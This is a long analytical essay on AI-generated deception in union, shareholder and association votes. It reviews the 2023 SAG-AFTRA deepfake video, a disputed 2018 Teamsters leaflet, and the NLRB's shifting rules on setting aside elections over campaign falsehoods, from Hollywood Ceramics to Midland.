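# Protecting votes inside organizations from AI-generated deception

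## Votes inside organizations and how fabricated material reaches them

Unions, companies, cooperatives, residents' associations and online communities settle many of their most important questions by vote. Workers vote on whether to have a union and whether to accept the contract it negotiates. Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers, and apartment owners decide whether to pay for a new roof. These voters depend on what the campaigns tell them, and AI tools now let almost anyone fabricate campaign material, such as a cloned voice, a video of a leader saying something she never said, a testimonial from a worker who does not exist, or a counterfeit notice. *Synthetic misrepresentation* here means a false impression that voters get from material that AI generated or altered. It differs from tampering with the count because it influences how people vote without changing ballots or totals.

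Much of the relevant law comes from union votes in the United States, because labor lawyers there have argued since the mid-20th century over what should happen when someone lies in a workplace campaign.

### The votes and who runs them

A *representation election* is a secret ballot in which employees decide whether a union will bargain for them. The National Labor Relations Board (the NLRB, or the Board), a US federal agency, runs these elections and reviews complaints about them. It oversaw 1,498 in 2025, down from 2,124 the year before, according to *NLRB-Overseen Union Elections Fell in 2025*, an analysis of Board data by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

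Once a union is in place, its members often get a *ratification vote* on each contract it negotiates. The union runs the vote itself, while the leaders who agreed to the contract normally campaign for it.

In an *officer election*, union members or their chosen delegates elect the union's leaders. The union runs this vote too, but a federal statute sets minimum standards. According to the Department of Labor's *Election Decisions*, a member files a written complaint, and the department investigates whether the union broke the rules and whether the violation may have affected the outcome. The second condition, the *outcome test*, is very important to anyone who wants a vote overturned. Some unions have had closer supervision or more direct voting than the statute requires. Teamsters locals chose convention delegates in 2026 under an outside election supervisor, and the United Auto Workers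 reelected their president that October by direct member vote, according to Labor Notes' *UAW President Shawn Fain Wins Reelection Victory* (2026).

Outside the unions, who runs the vote varies more. A company calls its own shareholder meeting, and most shareholders vote beforehand in response to a *proxy solicitation*, material that asks them to vote a particular way or to let someone else do so for them. In a residents' association or cooperative, the board, a managing agent or a few volunteers usually run the vote. In an online community, moderators or software may run it.

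Most of these votes are much smaller than public elections. According to *Headline Workers Organized by Unions Plummets in 2025*, from the labor-relations consultancy LRI Online, 60% of representation elections in 2025 involved 25 employees or fewer and only 2% involved 500 or more. The NLRB's *Cases Closed June 2026* (2026) lists 131 elections with 8,861 eligible voters, an average of about 68 each. One group, at a welding supplier in Michigan, had three voters. At a transportation company in New Castle, Pennsylvania, 28 people could vote and the union lost by 13 to 11. A fabricated recording could have reversed that result by getting two voters to switch sides, while one aimed at a Senate race has to sway thousands of people to matter.

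Campaigns can also be short. Members of SAG-AFTRA, the US union of actors and broadcasters, had about three weeks to vote on their 2023 contract with the studios, and voting opened five days after the two sides reached the deal (Dalton, 2023, *SAG-AFTRA strike that crippled Hollywood is officially over*). A false story that took a week to disprove could go uncorrected for about a third of that voting period.

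Most of these contests also have no reporters covering them. When a deepfake (a realistic AI fabrication of a real person) suggested in October 2025 that Catherine Connolly had quit the Irish presidential race, newspapers covered the fake at once, she condemned it publicly, and formal complaints followed. The OECD's *AI Deepfake Video Disrupts Irish Presidential Election* (2025) collects that coverage. In a vote among 28 transportation workers, no reporter is there to expose a fake. The workers can get corrections only from the employer or the union, each of which wants to win, or from one another.

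Members know their president's or chief negotiator's voice from meetings and calls, so they are more likely to trust a good clone of it than a stranger's voice. In a small workplace, though, a voter can walk over and ask the leader. The risk is probably greatest in a mid-sized union, where members know the leader's voice but cannot reach the leader to check.

### A representation election, step by step

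The process begins with a petition to one of the Board's regional offices. A union seeking recognition can file one, as can employees who want to remove their current union. According to the NLRB, an employer can file when a union has asked it for recognition, or when it has objective grounds to believe that the current union has lost its majority. The NLRB's *Conduct Elections* sets out what happens next. The filing must show support from at least 30% of the employees. The employer then posts a notice of the petition, and also sends it electronically if it normally communicates with those employees that way. Board agents try to get the parties to agree on the date, place, ballot languages and who may vote. If the parties cannot agree, the regional director holds a hearing and may order an election.

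Most of the persuading happens between the petition and the ballot. Both sides hand out leaflets, send messages and hold meetings, within limits. For example, the employer may not give a campaign speech to a massed audience on company time in the last 24 hours before the vote. The employer must also give the regional director a list of eligible voters' names and addresses, and post the Board's official notice of election at least three full working days before the vote. Somebody might want to counterfeit that notice because it is the only campaign document that comes from neither side.

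Employees then vote in secret, observers from each party may watch the count, and a majority of the votes cast decides the outcome. Any party then has seven days to file an *objection*, a formal request to set the election aside over campaign conduct. It must come with an offer of proof, which outlines the evidence. A week may be enough for an ordinary grievance, such as a supervisor's threat, but it is tight for a suspicious recording, because the losing side must discover the recording, establish that it is fake and, ideally, learn who made it.

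Who is behind fabricated material matters legally. The NLRB's *Election-related content*, a guide to what can void an election, covers misconduct by a party "or, in rare cases, a third party", if it may have affected the outcome. An employer that circulates a forged letter under its own name is clearly covered as a party, but an anonymous account that posts a cloned voice is not a party unless someone can connect it to one.

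The regional director rules on the objections, and the losing side can generally ask the Board in Washington to review the ruling. If the result stands and the union won, the Board certifies the union and the employer must bargain. If the result is set aside, the Board orders a new election, called a *rerun*. Bloomberg Law's *Food Company's Violations Trigger Rerun Vote, NLRB Judge Says* (2025) describes a ruling against Hearthside Food Solutions in Kentucky. The company had unlawfully fired workers, among other violations, and had played its plant manager's anti-union video in the breakroom up to and during the voting. The judge held that the video alone justified a second election. The video was genuine, and the case did not depend on recent technology.

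Reruns can come late. An NLRB docket from the Baltimore region concerns a workplace with seven eligible voters. The union filed its petition in June 2024, the order for an election came in May 2025, and the tally followed on 18 June, with six ballots under challenge and none counted. The union filed objections five days later. By the Center for American Progress count, the Board in Washington could not decide appeals for 345 days, until January 2026, because it lacked the three members it needs to decide cases. A remedy that comes this late does little for employees who have since changed jobs.

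### Four forms of deception

Campaigners can mislead voters in at least four ways, and AI does not help equally with each.

The oldest form of deception is a false claim made openly. For example, an employer puts its name on a leaflet that falsely says the union doubled its dues last year. Readers know who is making the claim and what that party wants. AI makes such leaflets cheaper to write and easier to translate, and lets a campaign tailor a version to every department, but readers still have their main defense, which is knowing the source.

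A fabricated statement attributed to a real person removes that defense, and AI has made such statements much easier to produce. Faking a recording of a union president used to require a skilled mimic or careful tape editing. In *Written Testimony of Duncan Crabtree-Ireland* (2024), SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, who is the victim in the case below, said software could now copy a voice convincingly from a four-second sample, which is shorter than most voicemail greetings. Consumer Reports, the US consumer group, told a Senate subcommittee in 2025 about its investigation of six free or cheap online voice-cloning services. Many neither asked for evidence of the speaker's consent nor collected identifying information about the customer. Someone can therefore fake a recording in minutes, at almost no cost, and stay anonymous.

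Fabricating material no longer takes much skill, either. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire residents received a call in President Biden's cloned voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. At a later U.S. Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal pointed out that the call was made by a street magician with no particular technical training.

An invented member testimonial can persuade voters because the speaker seems to be an ordinary colleague with nothing to gain, such as a driver who says, "I've driven for this company for twenty years and I'm voting yes." The forger doesn't need to impersonate anyone famous. Before image generators, the forger had to use a photo of a real person, which a suspicious reader could sometimes trace, but a generated face has no original to find. A campaign can also animate these faces and produce fifty talking testimonials in an afternoon,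 with speakers of different ages and accents.

A forger using a counterfeit official notice pretends to be the body running the vote and claims, for example, that the ballot deadline has moved, the meeting is canceled, or the government recommends voting no. Realism is where AI adds least to this kind of forgery, because official notices are plain text under a letterhead and a photocopier and correction fluid were always enough to fake them. AI does let the forger work faster, imitate an office's style fluently, and deliver the notice by phone in an imitation of the election officer's voice. The New Hampshire call was partly a counterfeit notice, because it was a fabricated statement that carried a voting instruction.

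The Board already treats these forms differently. It lets voters judge most openly false claims, but it may void an election if forged documents keep employees from recognizing propaganda or if an altered Board document seems to show the agency taking sides.

### The SAG-AFTRA video of 2023

The clearest known case of AI-generated misrepresentation in a union vote occurred in a vote about AI. SAG-AFTRA's members had been on strike for nearly four months when negotiators reached a tentative deal with the studios on 8 November 2023. The union's board approved it two days later with 86% in favor, and members voted from 13 November to 5 December. Dalton reported that all 145,000 members could vote, including the majority who did not work under the contract.

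During the campaign, someone posted a deepfake video on Instagram of Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who had negotiated the contract and was urging members to approve it. The video's maker was unknown. In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in April 2024, Crabtree-Ireland said the video showed him making false statements about the contract's terms and telling members to vote no. The caption disclosed in fine print that the video was a deepfake, but he testified that many members never saw or read the disclaimer, and that many contacted him to ask why he opposed his own deal.

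Crabtree-Ireland learned of the video through texts, emails and calls from people who knew him, according to an interview summarized in America's Work Force Union Podcast's *SAG-AFTRA's Crabtree-Ireland on AI Protections and Pension Merger*. Instagram voluntarily took it down after five days, when tens of thousands of people had seen it. He had no federal right to demand its removal. The NO FAKES Act, the bill he was testifying for, would create one. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026), a statement from the RIAA, the record industry's trade body.

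Iyer (2024), in *Transcript*, records Crabtree-Ireland telling the senators that "tens of thousands of people were misled" by the video. According to the podcast summary, tens of thousands saw it, which is a weaker and probably safer claim. Some viewers will have read the caption, some will have recognized a fake, and some were presumably not members. The messages he received are better evidence, since the members who sent them had evidently taken the video at face value or were unsure enough to ask. All of this rests on Crabtree-Ireland's account, and he had both a contract and a bill to defend, but nothing in the account is implausible.

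Drescher and Crabtree-Ireland told the membership that members had ratified the contract by 78.33% to 21.67%, on a turnout of 38.15%. With 145,000 eligible voters, roughly 55,000 people voted and the margin was about 31,000, so the contract would have failed if some 15,700 yes voters had switched to no.

The result doesn't show whether the video affected the vote, because nobody knows what the split would have been without it, and there was also plenty of honest opposition to the deal. Dalton reported that AI was the main driver of dissent and that prominent actors, including Justine Bateman and Matthew Modine, cited it as a reason to vote no. Crabtree-Ireland guessed that without the AI issue 99% would have approved. A no voter in December might have heard Modine, read the contract, watched the fake or done all of these. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Your TV/Theatrical Contracts AI Questions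 — Answered*, the union was also answering members' questions in information sessions and live Q&As, which may have undone some of the damage. The video could have lost the deal several thousand votes or a few dozen, or even helped it if enough members were annoyed into voting yes.

The case shows only that a fabricated video reached a large audience during a live vote and confused some members about their own negotiator's position. The side it attacked won comfortably, so the union's leaders had no reason to contest the vote. The same confusion could have decided the outcome in a group of 28.

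### The UPS testimonials of 2018

Five years earlier, Teamsters at the delivery company UPS were voting on a contract that their union's leadership, under General President James Hoffa, wanted them to accept. Teamsters for a Democratic Union (TDU), a dissident group within the union, was campaigning against it. What follows is TDU's version of events.

According to TDU's *Hoffa Caught Using Phony Member Profiles to Push Yes Vote at UPS*, the union's package division emailed members nationwide a leaflet in which UPS workers appeared to endorse the contract. Through a Google search, TDU found one driver's photograph in a four-year-old UPS tweet about Tom Camp, a driver from Michigan. The leaflet presented him, unnamed, as praising a new second tier of drivers, which TDU regarded as a giveback. TDU traced another picture to a business newspaper's profile of Ginny Odom, a long-haul driver. The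 leaflet presented her as saying that the contract meant the end of subcontracting, although UPS had reported earlier that year that she was retired.

TDU calls it "doubtful, but possible" that the union took photographs from the internet to illustrate the real opinions of other, working Teamsters, and treats Odom's retirement as settling the matter. But the union could still have put a retired woman's photograph above a working driver's real words, which would mislead readers about who was speaking even though the opinion was genuine. The article quotes no reply from Hoffa's side. The matching photographs are the strongest part of the accusation because anyone could check them, while TDU inferred that the quotations were invented.

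No AI was involved. If TDU is right, making the leaflet took only a search engine and a template. TDU caught the deception by finding the original photos, but a designer could now avoid that check by using a face from an image generator. The search would return nothing, and TDU would have to show that no such driver worked at UPS, which has depots all over the country.

The leaflet also arrived by the union's own email. Members are usually told to trust the *official channel*, a website, mailing list or notice board that they know belongs to the body running the vote. That advice protects them against an outsider like the maker of the SAG-AFTRA video, but it protects them much less when the people who control the channel are campaigning for one side.

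### How thin the record is

Very little has surfaced in unions since. The closest case in 2026 did not involve AI. As ballots were going out in a Teamsters Local 63 delegate election, a campaign postcard carried a QR code that led to an old Facebook page announcing "WE WON!" about a different election. A rival filed a *protest*, the equivalent of an objection in a supervised officer election, arguing that members would think the vote was over. The Office of the Election Supervisor rejected the protest in *Stedronsky, 2026 ESD 91* (2026). It found that the link was an oversight, that there was no evidence it had misled anyone, and that the margin was at least 547 votes.

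Some fabricated videos of union leaders target public politics rather than union votes. In September 2026, Lead Stories' *FAKE New York Times Videos Of Alyssa Milano, Rachael Harris, Sean Astin* (2026) debunked clips that falsely showed Astin, by then SAG-AFTRA's president, endorsing the slogan "All Democrats Are Criminals". Someone could use the same footage and tools to target a contract vote.

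The public record for union votes consists of one well-attested deepfake, one disputed leaflet from before the technology existed, and some near misses. The extent of such deception is even harder to judge in companies, residents' associations and cooperatives, because most of their votes leave no public record comparable to the Board's docket. The scarcity of known cases may mean that such deception is rare, but it may equally mean that few cases come to light. The OECD's incident monitor relies on news stories, so it will miss a cloned voice note in a warehouse group chat unless a journalist hears of it, and voters who believed the voice have no reason to contact a journalist.

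## The case for judging campaign claims

A neutral body can investigate a campaign after the vote and order a rerun if a serious falsehood may have decided the result, even when no reporter was there to catch it. The Board did this for about 18 of the 20 years between 1962 and 1982, and the members who believed in the policy clearly explained why.

### Laboratory conditions

The reasoning starts with *General Shoe*, a 1948 decision in which the Board compared an election to a laboratory experiment for finding out what employees want. The Board said its task was to provide conditions "as nearly ideal as possible" and to rerun the election if they fell too far short. It has used the phrase *laboratory conditions* to describe a fair election ever since.

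Shaw (1979) recounts in *General Knit Revives Hollywood Ceramics; The NLRB Again Prohibits Campaign Misrepresentations* that the National Labor Relations Board was ready to order a rerun election whether the fault was its own or someone else's, and that it refused to limit reruns to conduct that broke labor law. On this view, a rerun replaces an unreliable result rather than punishing anyone. A chemist who finds a dirty beaker repeats the measurement, whoever left it dirty. Similarly, employees who voted on false information deserve another vote even if nobody meant to mislead them.

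The Board promised to use this power sparingly because it could not police every detail of every campaign. In the 1950s it excused exaggeration, name-calling and even falsehood unless the propaganda was so misleading that employees could no longer choose freely. It ordered a new election in *Gummed Products* (1955) because a union's propaganda had been that misleading. The union had given out a handbill with false figures comparing the employer's wages with those at other companies. After the employer answered it, the union gave out a second handbill on the eve of the vote, calling the employer a liar.

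### The Hollywood Ceramics test

The Board turned this practice into a test in *Hollywood Ceramics* (1962). On the afternoon before the vote, the union handed out a bill in English and Spanish that compared the company's hourly rates with those at unionized plants. The company's rates left out incentive pay, while the rates for the union plants included incentive payments of at least 30%. Only one sentence below the table indicated this, and it was in English, though about a third of the employees understood only Spanish. The union won. *Should Representation Elections Be Governed By Principles Or Expediency?* (Krug and Gammer, 1986), a long defense of the test, reports that the regional director recommended letting the result stand. The Board set it aside, reasoning that employees who vote on the basis of a material falsehood have not made the free choice that the law promises them.

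The test covered only statements that departed substantially from the truth. Vague wording, extravagant promises, insults and minor distortions did not count, because voters expect them in a heated campaign. A substantial error counted even if it was honest. In *Snokist Growers* (1976), a delay in its own publications led a union to tell seasonal workers about a pension credit that had ended two months earlier. A federal appeals court still threw out the union's 314 to 310 win. The union would have lost its majority if two of its supporters had voted the other way.

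The statement also had to come too late for an effective reply. The Board preferred to let the other side answer a falsehood, and stepped in when it had no chance to do so. A lack of information could also prevent a reply. In *Snokist*, the employer had little time and lacked the information to rebut the pension claim.

Finally, the statement had to be likely to have a significant effect on the vote. The Board considered whether a statement of that kind tends to sway people, not whether it had changed anyone's mind, which would be hard to find out with a secret ballot. The courts also looked at the statement's subject and the margin of the vote. In *Graphic Arts Finishing* (1967), a union announced a day before the vote that strikers at another company had received $100,000 and that nobody had lost anything. Those strikers had in fact lost $600,000 in wages. The union won 91 to 83, with five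 ballots under challenge, and the court set the election aside.

### What the speaker knew and what voters could check

People give more weight to a claim when the speaker seems to be in a position to know, so the Board considered whether the party making the statement had special knowledge of the subject. Unions know what is in the contracts they negotiate, so employees tend to believe them about wages elsewhere. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Trancoa Chemical Corporation* (1962), a union claimed this knowledge in a leaflet, telling workers that they could not find out the truth about pay in their industry but that the union "has the facts and figures". The leaflet then presented three contracts the union had supposedly negotiated.

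The Board also considered what voters could check for themselves. An employee can check a claim about her own hourly rate against her payslip, but she can't check a claim about pay at a plant she has never heard of. The union in *Hollywood Ceramics* had not named the plants in its table, and the Board observed that naming them would have given employees some basis for judging whether the comparison was fair.

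The courts fitted these considerations into the test differently. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1973) treated them as part of the likely effect on the vote. In its view, a falsehood had little impact if employees could evaluate it from independent knowledge or had no reason to think the speaker knew anything special. The Seventh Circuit instead required that the false statement come from "a party with special knowledge of the truth", as it explained in *National Labor Relations Board v. Chicago Marine Containers Inc* (1984). This difference matters a good deal for anonymous fabrications, though it hardly mattered for signed leaflets.

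### General Knit and the return of the test

In 1977 the Board dropped the test in *Shopping Kart*, reasoning that employees can discount propaganda for themselves. It restored the test in *General Knit* on 6 December 1978, according to *N.L.R.B. v. Mosey Mfg. Co., Inc*, an appeals court case that was pending when the rule changed.

In that case, the union issued a last-minute leaflet that mocked General Knit for pleading poverty, mentioned its wealthy parent company, and then said that "this company" had made a profit of $19.3 million. Readers could not tell which company had made the profit. The union won a close election.

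The Board's majority accepted that most employees see through most propaganda, but it thought that a particular falsehood could still materially affect an election "no matter what the ultimate sophistication of a particular electorate". This premise is hard to dismiss because it requires only that a few people believe a false claim in a vote that a few people could decide. Many representation elections are that small. The members disagreed about the evidence on how often such claims actually change votes.

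Supporters of the test also expected it to deter lying. The dissenters in *Shopping Kart*, one of whom had been in the *Hollywood Ceramics* majority, warned that leaving false statements unreviewed would end up "tending to drive out the responsible statement". An honest campaign is at a disadvantage if its opponent can invent a wage figure the night before the vote and keep the win. Rerunning the election takes away at least part of what the opponent gained by lying.

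The two dissenters in *General Knit* worried more about delay, and pointed out that there had been fewer objections over false statements under *Shopping Kart*. The majority answered that a rule which gets rid of cases "at the expense of an important principle, is not a success". Shaw adds that only 7% of referred cases led to a new election, and infers that the test caused no real delay. That doesn't follow, because somebody had to deal with the other 93% too. The figure is better evidence that the Board seldom overturned a result. The workload would also be lighter now. *Pre-Election Campaign Propaganda and Activities Before the National Labor Relations Board* (Fuchs, 1963) cites a count of 7,300 elections in a year, about five times the number in 2025.

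### A false pay comparison, on paper and by AI

Suppose 60 warehouse workers are due to vote at 8 a.m. on a Thursday. At 9 p.m. on Wednesday, union organizers hand out a leaflet at the shift change. It lists order pickers' pay as $27 an hour at "union warehouses in this county" and $21 at this company. The $27 includes a production bonus, but the $21 leaves out a $4 bonus that this company also pays. The union wins 31 to 29, and the company objects.

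The leaflet departs substantially from the truth, because it claims a $6 gap when the real one is $2. The timing is less clear than it would have been in 1962, because the company can now text every worker within minutes. But it probably can't reply effectively, since it has only eleven hours overnight to get pay records from warehouses that the union hasn't named. The union negotiated the contracts at those warehouses, so workers will assume it knows the figures. They can check the $21 against their payslips, and some will spot the missing bonus, but they can't check the $27. A single switched vote would have produced a tie, which counts as a loss for the union. The Board of 1962 would very likely have ordered a new election.

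Now suppose the workers instead receive a pay table made with an AI tool. It covers forty job titles at three named warehouses, it looks like a page from a payroll system, and each worker gets it in her own language. The figures are just as false. The company needs the real pay records to prove that, but it doesn't have to prove that AI made the table, which is a large practical advantage when the losing side has only seven days to object. Intent is irrelevant, so the test also covers an organizer who asked a chatbot for local pay rates and passed on invented numbers in good faith.

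Replying in time is harder because the company has forty figures to correct. If different workers get different versions, it may not see them all before the polls open. Checking the figures is also harder, because a forger can name real warehouses to look credible and get the reader's own rate right to the cent so that she trusts the other rows. The Board did not have to consider this in 1962. Naming the warehouses used to help voters, and it still helps anyone with a friend who works at one.

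If the union sends the table under its own name, the answer on special knowledge is the same as before. If an anonymous account posts it as a leak from the payroll office, the Seventh Circuit's version of the test fails, because nobody can show that an unknown person had special knowledge. The First Circuit's version works better because the judges looked at what employees had reason to believe about the speaker, and a convincing payroll layout gives employees reason to believe the speaker had special knowledge. An organization adopting the test should use the First Circuit's wording.

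A party that expects to lose could then anonymously post a false table that favors its opponent and use the table to get the result thrown out. The Board does not normally let a party rely on its own misconduct, but it would first have to find out who posted the table.

### The charge of censorship

Defenders of the test had a good answer to the objection that an agency ruling on the truth of campaign literature is acting as a censor. The Board did not approve leaflets in advance, ban them, or fine their authors. It reviewed a leaflet after the vote, normally because a party had objected, and the remedy for a serious falsehood was a second election in which both sides could campaign again. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Southern Health Corp* (1975), a federal appeals court said the Board had chosen to conduct this review to deal with "flagrant and substantial" misconduct. The Board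 also did not apply the test mechanically. California's farm labor board, the ALRB (1979), noted that the federal Board had overturned elections only where a realistic appraisal showed damage to the integrity of the vote.

This reply does not fully remove the worry. If the prospect of a rerun deters liars, it will also make some honest campaigners cautious, especially since honest mistakes can lead to a rerun too. A small union with no research staff might leave out pay comparisons, although pay is what many voters most want to hear about. The harm is probably modest, because the test left campaigners a simple way to protect themselves. If a union names the plants it is comparing and hands out its table a week before the vote, the employer has time to answer, and the election is then much harder to overturn.

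### Later defenders, and the British rules

The Board gave up the *Hollywood Ceramics* test again in *Midland* (1982), but the argument for bringing it back has continued. Krug and Gammer argued that the Board has a statutory duty to protect free choice and cannot meet it by ignoring lies, though even they wanted a more flexible standard that would keep the Board out of the minutiae of campaigns. More recently, *NLRB Okays Union Campaign Deception* (2014), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called for a return to *Hollywood Ceramics*. It objected to the Board's decision in *Durham School Services* to let a Teamsters flyer stand. Its complaint is about unions, which made the false statements in most of the well-known cases. Procedure may partly explain this, because an employer that loses an election can get into court by refusing to bargain. Judging campaign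 claims would protect a union just as well if an employer circulated a fake recording that cloned its organizer's voice.

Britain also has a tribunal that oversees these votes, the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), but deception is not its main concern. The CAC can order a ballot when an employer and a union cannot agree on recognition, and both sides must refrain from "unfair practices". The government's *Code of Practice*, in force since 30 October 2026, lists these practices, which include dismissals, threats, payments for votes, pressure on workers to reveal how they will vote, and "undue influence", but not lying.

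Deception could still qualify as undue influence. The Code warns that workers might be "unduly influenced through subterfuge or misrepresentation", so it says campaigners should make clear whom they represent. It also advises a party to repudiate anonymous personal attacks that seem to help its side, and to tell all the workers it has done so. A fake recording of a union organizer would often fit that description. The advice is not binding in itself, but the CAC must take it into account where relevant. A complainant must also show that a party acted with a view to influencing the outcome, so an innocent error like the one in *Snokist* would fall outside the rule. It is unclear whether a false pay table would count. The new rules apply only to applications received from 30 October 2026, according to *Complain about unfair practice during a recognition ballot*, so the CAC has had little time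 to decide.

Where the British rules do apply, they are in some ways stronger than *Hollywood Ceramics*. The CAC can act before the vote and order a party to mitigate the harm, possibly by sending a correction. It can also order a fresh ballot, and after a second violation it can award or refuse recognition outright. Under the 2005 *Code of Practice Access and Unfair Practices*, a complaint succeeded only if the practice had changed, or was likely to change, how someone voted or meant to vote. The government has dropped that condition. It has also dropped a sentence saying that workers expect overstatement and exaggeration "and can deal with it", but kept the assurance that workers who listen to both sides can evaluate what they hear.

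## The case for trusting voters to discount propaganda

The *Hollywood Ceramics* test, which let the Board set elections aside over serious last-minute falsehoods, had an opponent on the Board by 1973. Its critics thought that working adults could judge campaign claims for themselves, and that having the Board do it caused delay without making elections fairer. The idea was older than the test. *NLRB Permits False Campaign Statements in Union Representation Elections* (Patterson, 1978) quotes a 1945 decision in which the Board said it had never weighed "the truth or falsehood of official union utterances". The critics won a majority on the Board in 1977, lost it the next year, and won it back in 1982.

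### A false profit figure at Shopping Kart

On the evening of 19 June 1974, a union official told employees of Shopping Kart Food Market that their employer had made a profit of $500,000 in the past year, when the real profit was about $50,000. He did not say where he got his figure. The employees voted the next day and chose the union.

The regional director upheld the result under the old test. He found no evidence that the official knew the company's profits, or that employees could reasonably have thought he did. All five members of the Board agreed that the union should keep its win, so they had no need to change the law, but three of them voted to change it on 8 April 1977. Members Penello and Walther wrote the main opinion and Chairman Murphy cast the third vote, while Members Fanning and Jenkins dissented from the new rule.

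Penello and Walther complained that the old test restricted speech, forced the Board to pick through propaganda, increased litigation, and left election results unsettled. They also said that the Board and the courts applied it differently. They would have accepted these problems if employees had needed the protection, but they thought employees no longer did, because people were better educated and Board elections had become familiar. They also relied on a new study of 31 elections, in which most employees' votes matched the intentions they had stated several weeks earlier. They wrote that employees were "mature individuals who are capable of recognizing campaign propaganda" and discounting it.

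Murphy would still have set aside an election over "an egregious mistake of fact" in the most extreme cases. So would the two dissenters, and Krug and Gammer point out that this made three of the five members. The Board had announced that it would let voters judge what was true, even though most of its members still wanted an exception for the worst lies.

The dissenters also trusted Shopping Kart's employees to judge the $500,000 claim for themselves, because it was a small store in an industry known for thin profits. But they disagreed with the majority's new rule, under which the Board would presume that every electorate could see through every claim. The old test had let the Board decide this case by case.

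### A tied vote at Midland National Life

The employer made the misleading claims in *Midland National Life Insurance* (1982). According to VanHofwegen's summary for law students, *Midland National Life Insurance Co. v. Local 304A*, the Board had already set aside one election at the company and ordered another. Just before the second vote, the company falsely told employees that the union had caused a strike that closed a large local employer and had bargained at length with two others without success.

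The company also reproduced part of a financial report that the union had filed with the Department of Labor. The report showed no money spent on behalf of individual members. The company did not explain that the form asked only for such spending beyond normal operating expenses. Employees could easily conclude that the union paid its officers and did nothing for anyone else.

The company handed out this material on the afternoon before the election, and the union learned of it three and a half hours before the polls opened. The vote was 107 to 107, excluding 20 challenged ballots, and the tie counted as a loss for the union. The hearing officer applied the old test and recommended a new election.

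The Board refused by three votes to two on 4 August 1982, according to the NLRB's *Board Decisions* index. Chairman Van de Water and Members Zimmerman and Hunter certified the result and returned to the *Shopping Kart* rule, without Murphy's exception for egregious mistakes. The Board would no longer overturn an election because a campaign statement was false, but it would still act on forgeries. Fanning and Jenkins dissented again, accusing the majority of leaving employees at the mercy of unscrupulous campaigners.

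These facts are about the worst for defending the rule. The material was seriously misleading, the union had almost no time to answer, and one more vote would have changed the result. As Krug and Gammer note, the majority said little about any of this. Anyone who supports *Midland* has to believe that the rule does enough good in other cases to make up for ones like this.

### What voters and the Board gain

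The argument is that employees already know the union wants members and the employer would rather not bargain, so they expect both to exaggerate. They also know their own workplace better than any official in Washington. Krug and Gammer reply that even a sophisticated voter cannot evaluate a claim if she lacks the specific facts. They add that unions and employers would hardly keep spending money on campaigns that did not work. The spending suggests that campaigns win votes, but it doesn't show that false claims win more votes than true ones.

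Voters also hear from the other side. A union that can't count on the Board to intervene has good reason to monitor what the employer tells people and prepare answers early. This works well against a claim made two weeks before the vote but badly against one made the night before. Krug and Gammer complain that under *Midland* "he who lies last lies best", and the rule provides no good remedy for last-minute lies.

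The complaint about inconsistency is stronger. The union's leaflet in *General Knit* said the employer had made a large profit, when it had lost more than $5 million. The majority sent the case back for investigation without deciding whether the leaflet was bad enough to void the election. Penello assumed that it would be, and Murphy thought that it would not. If two experienced Board members could read the same leaflet and predict opposite results, a union organizer drafting the next one had little hope of knowing what was allowed. The legal scholar Derek Bok had warned in 1964 that any standard of truth would produce "vague and inconsistent rulings which baffle the parties and provoke litigation". Krug and Gammer answer that judges also differ over bail and child custody, and nobody proposes to stop them from deciding. But the Board could choose not to judge leaflets, while somebody has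 to decide who gets custody of a child.

Inconsistency also gave employers that lost before the Board some reason to keep litigating, because the courts set elections aside more freely than the Board did. An employer could refuse to bargain, wait for the Board to find that it had broken the law, and then argue in court that the union's leaflet had spoiled the election. Even if the court eventually ruled for the union, the employees had no contract in the meantime.

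Objections over false statements were a small part of the Board's work under the old test. In fiscal 1976, the test's last full year, the Board ran 8,899 elections, and nearly 90% drew no objection of any kind. Board member John Truesdale later calculated that objections over false statements had delayed 3.4% of the elections, and that nine cases had reached the appeals courts. Patterson cites 250 to 450 such cases a year in the early and mid-1970s, of which only 25 to 27 a year ended in a rerun. The Board therefore examined between nine and eighteen complaints for every election it reran, and most of the complaints only caused delay.

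The delay could be long. Shopping Kart's employees voted in June 1974 and waited until April 1977 for the Board's decision, although Patterson suggests the Board may have taken longer than usual because it was reconsidering the rule. One case can't show what was typical. The *Midland* majority had the records to calculate an average but, as Krug and Gammer complain, published no such study.

It is also unclear whether dropping the test reduced complaints. The *General Knit* dissenters thought it had. But the *Midland* dissenters cited an internal audit which found that elections with allegations of misleading statements rose from 327 in 1976 to 357 in 1978, while the total number of elections fell to 8,464. Some losing parties may have hoped that their case was egregious enough for Murphy, or that the Board would change its mind again, as it did that December. A rule expected to last would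 probably have discouraged more complaints.

At the 1976 rate, the 1,498 elections of 2025 would have produced about 50 complaints over false statements and perhaps four or five reruns. The Board could handle that many, but a cooperative with three volunteers on its election committee might struggle with a single complaint. The Board is also independent of both campaigns, whereas the officials who run a union's ratification vote may have negotiated the contract. Members who oppose the contract could reasonably object if those officials decided which criticisms of it were true. This is probably the best argument for letting voters judge the truth of campaign claims, and it applies more strongly to votes that the Board does not run.

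### Why the rule kept changing

The Board adopted the test once, dropped it twice and restored it once in twenty years.

| Date | Decision | What the Board did | Members' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | *Hollywood Ceramics* | Adopted a test for serious, late falsehoods | Three for the opinion; two agreed only with the result |
| 8 April 1977 | *Shopping Kart* | Dropped the test | 3–2 on the rule; unanimous on the result |
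| 6 December 1978 | *General Knit* | Restored the test | 3–2 |
| 4 August 1982 | *Midland* | Dropped the test again | 3–2 |

Nobody who voted in more than one of these cases changed sides. Fanning supported the test in all four, and Jenkins in the last three. Penello and Murphy voted against it in both 1977 and 1978. The majority shifted because presidents appointed new members. Murphy and Walther joined Penello on the Board before *Shopping Kart*, and Truesdale replaced Walther before *General Knit*. Van de Water was chairman by 1982, and according to a press report in the Reagan Library, he took the Board in a new direction after President Reagan appointed him. Gardner notes in *N.L.R.B. Campaign Propaganda* that new presidential appointments came immediately before each of the three reversals.

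New evidence seems to have mattered less. The *Shopping Kart* majority could cite the voting study, which appeared in full in 1976, but Penello had already opposed the test in 1973, and the Board restored the test in 1978 even though it had the same study. Administrative cost didn't settle the question either, since both sides looked at similar numbers and disagreed about whether fair elections were worth the trouble.

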